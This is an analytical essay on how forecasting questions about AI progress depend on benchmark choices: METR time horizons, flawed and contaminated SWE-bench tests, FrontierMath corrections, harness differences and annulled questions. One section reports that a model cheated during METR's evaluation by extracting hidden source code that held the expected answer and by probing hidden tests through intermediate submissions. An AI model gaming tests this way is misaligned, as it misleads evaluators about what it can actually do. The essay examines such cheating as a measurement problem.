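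The starting date makes a larger difference. With the new suite, METR estimated a doubling time of 196 days since 2019 (using old estimates for the earliest models), 131 days since 2023, and 89 days since 2024. A forecasting question on whether the horizon doubles in less than four months could therefore resolve "yes" or "no" on the same data.

Errors in the human working times matter less. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, allowed for failed human attempts and uncertainty about the times, and the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. A systematic error could change the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. This difference is expected, because overestimating every task's length by the same factor would lengthen all the horizons by that factor without changing their doubling time. The result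 would be less reassuring if METR had used more skilled people for the harder tasks, which the analysis couldn't test.

Even a correct doubling time may not describe steady progress in ability. Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, refitted the data without assuming that difficulty for AI rises evenly with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly any harder for AI. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are tenfold increases. The leading models crossed that range between 2023 and 2025, so some of the rapid growth in those years may not predict growth at longer task lengths.

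### Three values for one model

When METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, the model cheated more often than any public model METR had tested with the same basic harness. In one task, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In others, it used its intermediate submissions to learn about hidden tests. METR (2026) calculated the 50% horizon in three ways.

| Treatment of cheating | 50% horizon | 95% interval |
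|---|---|---|
| Count it as failure | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard the attempt | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count it as success | Over 270 hours | Not given |

METR usually counts cheating as failure. This is the most sensible default for a forecasting question, because a model that reads the answer hasn't shown that it can do the work. But it may underestimate a model that cheated on a task it could have solved honestly. Discarding the cheating attempts avoids assuming that the model would have failed, although it leaves no data for several of the most informative long tasks. METR didn't consider any of the three numbers robust.

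A question asking whether GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon exceeded 24 hours would resolve "no" by the first method and "yes" by the other two. Possibly neither answer counts. METR's policy is to add a public model to its chart once it has an estimate it can stand behind, and GPT-5.6 Sol was still missing in early September. METR also skips some models, and its evaluations usually take at least one or two weeks, which matters for questions with year-end deadlines.

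These are the main choices that a question writer should settle for either measure.

| Choice | Epoch Capabilities Index | METR time horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Epoch AI's index or a company's own, and the date of the table | The task suite, and whether a successor can replace it |
| Value | The best model's lead over a named older one, from the same table | The 50% or the 80% horizon |
| Uncertain results | What to do if a model has too few scores | Whether a value that METR calls unreliable counts |
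| Cheating | Whether to accept Epoch AI's treatment of disputed scores | Failure, success or a discarded attempt |
| Growth rate | First date, models included and method of fitting | First date, models included and method of fitting |
| Late results | A deadline for the model's release and a later one for its score | A deadline for the model's release and a later one for its measurement |

### Real work and revenue

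A well-specified question about METR's horizon can still give a misleading picture of what AI does at work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* estimates how often the company's agents complete real research tasks on their own. Between March and October 2026, their success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours.

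Fitting METR's curve through the middle of those two ranges gives a 50% horizon of about 50 minutes in March and a little over two hours in October. Both are far below GPT-5.6 Sol's horizon, which is 11.3 hours even when cheating counts as failure, but the growth is about as fast as METR's trend. The 80% horizon grows only from about 13 minutes to 16. Two averages can't support a precise fit, and the 80% values lie well outside the range of the data. Still, these estimates suggest that a question writer could make progress look fast or slow by choosing the success rate.

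In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam finds a similar slowdown at 80% success in OpenAI's data from June to October. He argues that extending METR's chart with the Epoch Capabilities Index greatly overestimates the length of real research tasks that AI can manage. This is a strong argument against treating a benchmark horizon as a description of office work. The measure can still be useful for comparing models, as long as forecasters know they are predicting performance on tidy tasks with automatic scoring.

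Company revenue avoids some of these problems. It has no practical maximum over the next few years, and nobody has to invent new tasks when models improve. It also includes what customers pay for messy work that a benchmark would leave out. AI Futures Project considers revenue one of the most important developments to track. Forecasters for 2025 were much further off on revenue than on most benchmark scores, so they still have a lot to learn about predicting it.

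The question still needs a precise definition. Suppose a company's monthly revenue grows at a steady rate from $1 billion one December to $2 billion the next. Its annualised revenue in the final month is $24 billion, but it has taken in only about $17.8 billion over the year. The question writer must also specify which companies count, whether sales through a partner count in full, and what happens if two companies merge.

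Private companies can choose when to publish their revenue and which figure to give. Anthropic's revenue should become easier to check because the company, as Newsroom America notes, recently sold shares to the public. A listed company has to publish regular accounts, which provide an official source for questions about its revenue in a given quarter and are easier to check than an annualised figure from an interview.

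Revenue is a poor substitute for a capability measure. It can double because twice as many people pay for the same model, or stay flat because competition halves the price of a better one. It also excludes models that a company doesn't sell. The Indian Express reported that the systems behind the recent speed-up in Anthropic's research were unreleased, so they could have made the next model arrive sooner without earning any revenue.

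## Leaked, faulty and revised tests

Mistakes in a test and leaked answers can go unnoticed for years, whereas forecasters can see saturation coming as public scores approach 100%. Some forecasting questions have become impossible to resolve, such as AI Digest's question about a risk category that OpenAI later deleted. Others have had two defensible answers, because the score depended on the version of the test or on who ran it. A question can also resolve easily on a score that no longer measures what forecasters thought it did, as happened with SWE-bench Verified.

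### SWE-bench Verified after the forecast

In AI Digest's survey for 2025, the median forecast for SWE-bench Verified was 88%, and the record at the end of the year was 80.9%. Less than two months later, OpenAI, which had put the Verified set together in 2024, stopped reporting scores on it. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) gives two reasons: many of the tests reject correct answers, and models have seen some of the answers in training.

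Each problem starts from a real bug report in one of 12 open-source Python projects. The model receives the report and the code from before the project's developers fixed the bug, and has to write its own fix. Hidden tests then check that the bug is gone and everything else still works. The developers wrote those tests to check their own fix, so the tests may fail a different fix that works just as well.

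OpenAI already knew that the original SWE-bench contained faulty problems. In 2024 it had software engineers review 1,699 of them, three to a problem, and kept the 500 that seemed sound. The new audit covered the 138 problems that OpenAI's o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 runs. At least six engineers reviewed each problem, and they found serious flaws in 82 of them (59.4%).

The most common flaw, found in 35.5% of the audited problems, was a test that passes only if a repair matches some detail of the developers' solution. In one problem, the tests import a function called `get_annotation`, which the bug report never mentions, so a working repair that uses any other name fails. In another 18.8%, the tests check for things the problem description doesn't mention. For example, the developers of a mathematics library fixed three bugs in one change, and the benchmark describes only one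 of them but tests for all three.

Those 82 problems are 16.4% of the benchmark. If their tests rejected every correct answer, a model with no inside knowledge could score at most 83.6%. The forecast of 88% would then have been unreachable, and the result of 80.9% would have been close to the maximum. On the simple S-shaped curve used earlier for Alder and Birch, a score of 80.9% places a model 1.4 units above the test's difficulty if the ceiling is 100%, and 3.4 units above it if the ceiling is 83.6%.

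### Evidence against a ceiling at 84%

OpenAI's count is much higher than an earlier one by Brand and Denain (2025), who estimated in *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?* that 5% to 10% of the problems were faulty. They examined by hand 40 of the 85 problems that none of the five best leaderboard entries had solved, and judged 14 invalid. Applying that rate to all 85 gives an error rate of about 6% for the whole benchmark. The estimate rises to 10% if problems that only one or two of the entries had solved are assumed to have similar faults.

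If 35% of OpenAI's 138 problems were invalid, as in Brand and Denain's sample, that would be 48 problems, or just under 10% of the benchmark. The two estimates therefore differ mainly in how often the reviewers judged the test to be at fault when a model failed. OpenAI put more people on each problem, and another team rechecked every fault they reported. But Brand and Denain judged the problems harshly to find an upper limit, so OpenAI's much higher rate is surprising.

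The models' results also make a hard ceiling at 84% unlikely. Together, the models Epoch AI tested had solved 87% of the problems, leaving about 65 unsolved. If OpenAI is right about the 82, and both counts cover the same 500 problems, models had already solved at least 17 of those supposedly near-impossible problems. OpenAI itself found that GPT-5.2 had solved 31 problems that its reviewers considered almost impossible.

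In April 2026, Anthropic reported a score of 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, up from 80.8% for Claude Opus 4.6, according to *Overview*, an online summary of Anthropic's system card. That score leaves about 30 problems unsolved, so the model must have passed at least 51 of the 82 that OpenAI had judged flawed.

A commenter on *Claude Mythos System Card Preview* had been converting SWE-bench Verified scores into time horizons, but had never published the results because the test seemed to saturate well below 100%. The commenter wrote that the horizons "could really be anything" if the saturation point was unknown. By this method, the new score raised the 50% horizon from 6 hours to 34.4 hours.

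The record therefore passed 88% about three months after the survey's deadline. Epoch AI had already advised forecasters against changing their views much because of the overestimate, and that advice looks good if the later scores were genuine.

### Answers in the training data

OpenAI attributed the 31 solved problems to contamination. In one of them, the hidden tests require a parameter called `edit_only`, which the problem description doesn't clearly specify. GPT-5.2's reasoning included the detail that the Django web framework had added a parameter of that name around version 4.1, and its solution included the parameter.

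OpenAI had GPT-5 question three models about each problem, for up to 15 turns, to see whether other companies' models had the same advantage. All three could reproduce some of the original repairs or problem descriptions. Given only a problem's ID number, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview produced the description and the repair with the right line numbers. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted a programmer's comment word for word.

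A weakness of the experiment was that GPT-5 had the answers and could have revealed them. OpenAI used another model to check for this and then read the worst cases by hand. It reported examples of contamination but didn't estimate how many points memorization had added to any model's score, so a forecaster can't subtract the effect from 80.9%.

The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark* suggests that OpenAI may have a strategic motive, because a leaked test can make rivals, especially open-source models, look better than they are. That is a reason to check OpenAI's claims, some of which are easy to check because the problems and their tests are public. OpenAI also included its own model among the contaminated ones.

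Anthropic tried to measure the effect of memorization on Mythos Preview's score. According to *SWE-bench*, a page of the same online summary, a Claude model estimated the probability that each answer came from memory. It looked for copied code and distinctive comments, and ignored similarities that any competent programmer would produce. The score stayed high even when Anthropic aggressively filtered out suspect answers. This is good evidence against wholesale copying, but a model that remembers only the name `edit_only` can write the rest of the repair itself, and a search for copied code might miss that.

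People may also reject code that passes the tests. METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026) reports that the maintainers who judged the models' repairs would have accepted only 68% of the original human ones. Their projects had accepted all of those originals, so reviewers evidently disagree a lot about what is good enough. METR allows for this by dividing the models' acceptance rates by 68%, and still finds that many passing repairs would not be accepted. A forecaster who treated 80.9% as the share of such bugs that a company could leave to AI would have been too optimistic, even if every test had been sound.

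### The recommended replacement

In February, OpenAI advised other developers to report scores on SWE-bench Pro instead. Scale AI, which supplies data for training and testing models, built this harder benchmark with 731 public problems in several programming languages. OpenAI searched it for leaks and found fewer and milder cases, and no model could recite a complete fix.

In July 2026, OpenAI withdrew the recommendation. Its *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* describes an audit in which an automatic filter flagged 286 problems as possibly broken. A researcher working with AI agents confirmed that 200 of them were broken. A separate group of engineers, with five reviewing each problem, counted 249 broken ones.

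| | SWE-bench Verified | SWE-bench Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Problems | 500 | 731 in the public set |
| Problems that people reviewed | 138 | 286 |
| Judged broken | 82 | 200 or 249 |
| Share of the benchmark | 16.4% | 27.4% or 34.1% |
| Highest score without the broken problems | 83.6% | 72.6% or 65.9% |
| Highest score mentioned by mid-2026 | 93.9% | 80.3% |

On both benchmarks, models scored higher than they could have if they had failed every broken problem. On SWE-bench Pro, this is partly because some tests are too lax and accept an incomplete repair. The engineers considered this the main fault in 9.4% of the benchmark, and the researcher and agents in 4.1%. But if models passed all of those problems and failed the other broken ones, they would score at most around 76%. Models have scored higher than that, so they must also have passed some tests that were too strict or unclear, by luck,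 memory or a good guess at what the developers had in mind.

A broken problem can raise or lower a score, so subtracting the error rate doesn't correct the result. The best score on SWE-bench Pro rose from 23.3% to 80.3% in eight months. Some of that was surely real improvement, but a question writer who followed OpenAI's advice in February would have had another doubtful benchmark by July.

### FrontierMath's corrections

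Most of FrontierMath's problems are unpublished, which makes leaks less likely, but many had errors. A notice of 11 May 2026 on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reports that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. In June, Epoch AI released a second version. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, this version corrected 135 problems and removed 12, together 42% of the original 350.

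Forecasters had expected far fewer errors. In the discussion of Metaculus' question *Will an AI achieve >85% performance on the FrontierMath benchmark before 2026?*, one argument against a high score was that the benchmark's error rate was "probably 10%". The question resolved "no", and the record score was so far below 85% that fixing the faulty problems would probably not have changed the answer.

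The corrections matter more for forecasts of an exact score. AI Digest's respondents had come within a point of the 2025 result, but according to Backlist's *FrontierMath v2 audit fixed errors in 42% of problems*, the corrections raised scores across the board. If the same models had been tested on the corrected version in December, the forecast would have been too low. The models' ranking stayed broadly the same, so a question about which company would lead would have been safer than one about its score.

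Smaller corrections can also change the answer to a forecasting question after its deadline. In January 2026, Epoch AI found a fault in the grading program for one of Tier 4's 48 private problems and a fault in the text of another. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* lists GPT-5.2 Pro among the models that got both right after the corrections. Each problem is worth about two percentage points, so the model's score could have risen by about four points three weeks after the end of 2025.

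### One model with two scores

Epoch AI's best result for o3 on FrontierMath was about six percentage points below the 25% that OpenAI had announced. Epoch AI had no part in OpenAI's tests, but suggested that OpenAI may have used a better harness or more computing power. It also suggested that OpenAI may have tested the model on the 180 problems that existed in November 2024, while Epoch AI used a later set of 290.

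Changing the harness can affect scores by much more than that. Brand and Denain got a score of 33% for a DeepSeek model on SWE-bench Verified, while DeepSeek reported 57.6% with another harness. In September 2026, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% on the ARC-AGI-3 puzzles with ARC Prize's standard harness. On the same day, it scored 99.9% with a harness that uses OpenAI's own methods for managing the model's context (ARC Prize, *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, 2026). A question about "the best score on ARC-AGI-3" would have had two answers 37 points apart. The lower score is better for comparing companies, but someone who wants to know what the model can do with good tools might reasonably prefer the higher one.

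Naming an evaluator in advance would settle that argument, provided the evaluator publishes a score. The rules of Manifold's *What will be o3's score on FrontierMath?* gave OpenAI's figure priority over Epoch AI's and excluded OpenAI's pre-release announcement. When OpenAI released o3, its documentation omitted FrontierMath. A trader pointed out that Epoch AI had measured 10%, and the market's creator decided to wait the two weeks the rules allowed in case OpenAI published a result.

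An evaluator may also change its methods. In November 2025, Epoch AI increased tenfold the amount of text a model could read and write on a FrontierMath problem, because more and more models were reaching the limit. In February 2026, it improved its harness for SWE-bench Verified, and scores rose significantly, according to its page *SWE-bench Verified*. If a forecasting question relies on Epoch AI's leaderboard, a change like this can lead to a record score without any new model.

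Leaving a few problems out of a test has mattered less. Epoch AI runs 484 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because the others don't work reliably on its computers, and OpenAI tested GPT-5 on 477. Epoch AI calculates that its omissions would change one model's score by only 0.1 points.

### Tests that keep changing

OSWorld, the test of everyday computer use, doesn't have fixed versions. A major update in July 2025, half a year after AI Digest's respondents made their forecasts, changed most of its tasks, and its makers have since rewritten the instructions for another 10%. About a tenth of the tasks depend on live web pages, so they can become easier or harder without anyone editing them.

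The later correction of the survey's OSWorld result from 66.3% to 72.6% doubled the error of the crowd's median forecast, which was 60%. It also moved the result from below to just above the score of students who had tried the original tasks, which Binksmith and colleagues gave respondents as 72.4%. Neither result can be soundly compared with that score to judge whether AI had caught up with people at using a computer, because the students had done a different set of tasks.

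The RE-Bench result of 1.13 left out two of the seven tasks. If the model had averaged 0.5 on those, its overall score would have been 0.95. If it had averaged 1.5, the score would have been 1.24. The median forecast was 1.1, so it could have been too high or too low depending on the scores for the missing tasks.

LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark, regularly replaces its problems, which makes leaks less of a worry. In late 2025, the median expert on the Forecasting Research Institute's panel expected a top score of 14% on its hard problems in 2026. Soon after the survey closed, GPT-5.2 scored 33% on the set from the third quarter of 2025. The institute says the question will resolve at 33% or more, even if models do worse on later sets.

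A reader of the institute's post pointed out that the hard part of the set had only 15 problems. GPT-5.2 had solved five, and the four best earlier models had together solved three. The forecast therefore differed from the result by about three problems.

Counting the best score on any set also makes a high score by luck more likely. Suppose a model solves 20% of such problems on average. Its chance of solving at least five out of 15 (33%) is about 16% on one set but 51% on at least one of four, if the sets are equally hard and the results are independent. The experts were probably still too cautious, but 33% on 15 problems is weak evidence that AI had already reached the level they expected in 2030.

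### The deleted category

When OpenAI replaced its risk ratings in April 2025, it stopped rating the risk that a model could persuade people to change their beliefs. AI Digest's respondents had given a 40% chance that OpenAI would rate this risk as "high" for a model by the end of the year. OpenAI planned to address the risk instead through its rules for how models behave and its restrictions on political campaigning.

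AI Digest annulled the question, which was fairer than resolving it literally. The literal answer was "no", because OpenAI hadn't reported a high rating by the deadline, but scoring it that way would have rewarded people for an administrative change unrelated to how persuasive the models were. A forecaster who had said 5% would have received an almost perfect Brier score of 0.0025, against 0.16 for one who had said 40%.

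The question about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks could still resolve "yes" because OpenAI kept assessing biological and chemical risks under the new framework, and the resolver could compare those assessments with the old criteria. The resolver had no new rating to compare for persuasion.

Companies can also change what a question measures by buying other companies. AI Digest's revenue question included xAI, which bought the social network X after the survey's forecasts were made but before they were resolved. Binksmith and colleagues decided to estimate xAI's revenue from AI and leave out the rest. This kept the question close to what forecasters had meant to predict, but the answer then depended partly on an estimate.

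### What the platforms decided

Question writers on Manifold have tried several rules for cases in which FrontierMath changes or a score is missing.

| Market | Rule |
|---|---|
| *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* | Use the original problems, or a best guess from public information if nobody provides that score |
| *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* | Use the version most like the current one, or the last known score if there are no new ones |
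| *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score by Dec 31, 2026?* | Use the updated version if it is about as difficult |

The writer of the first market commented on Manifold that Epoch AI would probably be willing to share results for the original problems. Traders on a later Manifold version of the market were less sure whose results would count. OpenAI had claimed 32% for o3-mini, a smaller model, and an earlier market had apparently already resolved based on that figure. One trader thought they might have to reverse that resolution if AI Digest rejected the claim. Another saw no reason to trust companies' own numbers.

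Manifold's question *Top FrontierMath score in 2025?* would have resolved to OpenAI's 25.2% if no new score had appeared. This rule guaranteed an answer, but it counted a lack of reports as a lack of progress, and its default was a figure that Epoch AI's own tests of o3 didn't reproduce.

The answer to a 2026 question could depend heavily on whether it counts scores on the original or the corrected problems. In one copy of Manifold's *What will be the best FrontierMath Tier 4 score*, traders favoured a score of 60% to 70%, giving it a 30% chance, and gave only a 4% chance to a score of 90% or more. GPT-6 Astra has since scored 97.6% on the corrected problems. Epoch AI had corrected or removed 19 of the original 50. If every fault had made the right answer count as wrong, a perfect mathematician would have scored 62% on the original test, though the true figure may be higher because some faults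 were less serious. The same model could therefore land in the traders' favourite range on the original test and in one of their least likely ranges on the corrected one.

The corrected version is the more sensible choice, because nobody was interested in how well AI could match a faulty answer key. But "about as difficult" is an odd criterion for it, because a problem with a wrong answer in the key is impossible, and correcting the answer makes it easier.

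Metaculus instead annulled the Tier 4 part of its question *What will be the highest scores in these AI benchmarks*, which asked about scores before September 2026, and kept the parts about three other benchmarks. The June revision is the most likely reason. Annulment protects people who had carefully forecast a score on the old problems, but it also means they learn nothing from the question.

### Choosing a remedy

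Specifying the benchmark version in the question is the simplest protection against edits like OSWorld's. It wouldn't have helped with SWE-bench Verified, which had stayed the same since 2024, giving developers' models time to learn the answers and leaving its mistakes uncorrected. Evaluators may also stop using an old version once a better one exists, so a question that requires the old version may never get a score.

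A question that names the evaluator and fixes the harness avoids the kind of disagreement that arose over o3 and ARC-AGI-3. SWE-bench's official leaderboard now defaults to a view in which every model runs in the same simple environment. The Center for AI Safety, a research organisation, says in *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* that it uses one setup for every model on its own dashboard. A standard harness makes models easier to compare but probably underestimates some of them, because developers tune their models to work with particular tools. A question writer who wants to measure the best that AI can do should therefore allow other harnesses and say who decides whether a result is credible.

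Keeping the problems private makes leaks less likely, but someone always has access. OpenAI commissioned and owns 300 of the FrontierMath problems, and it can see the statements and solutions of all but 50, according to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark*. This doesn't show that OpenAI trained its models on them, but forecasters predicting those models' scores have to take OpenAI's word that it didn't. Privacy also keeps outsiders from checking the problems for mistakes. Anyone could inspect the problems in SWE-bench Verified, whereas FrontierMath was about a year and a half old before Epoch AI's review corrected two fifths of it.

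When a test changes, an organiser can run a few older models on both versions. Epoch AI has calculated scores on the corrected FrontierMath for a selection of earlier models. If the corrections alone had raised an old model's score from 30% to 40%, forecasters could estimate how much of a new record was due to the corrections. The estimate would be least reliable near the top of the scale, where the old version's faults lowered scores most.

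Platforms regularly annul questions as a last resort. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) write that Metaculus has historically annulled about 8% of its questions across all subjects. In AI Digest's survey, one of the 11 questions due by the end of 2025 was annulled. Bosse and colleagues also had an expert check 100 questions written by their software, and three needed annulment. All three lacked the data needed to resolve them, in two cases because the source named in the question didn't publish it. The software that resolved the questions flagged only one of the three and gave the other two definite answers.

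Annulling questions could also distort the record of how well people forecast AI. Researchers have the most reason to audit a benchmark when scores get high or stop rising, so annulled questions may often be about the tests on which AI improved fastest. Organisers could reduce this problem by publishing how the forecasts would have scored on each version of the test, without awarding points.
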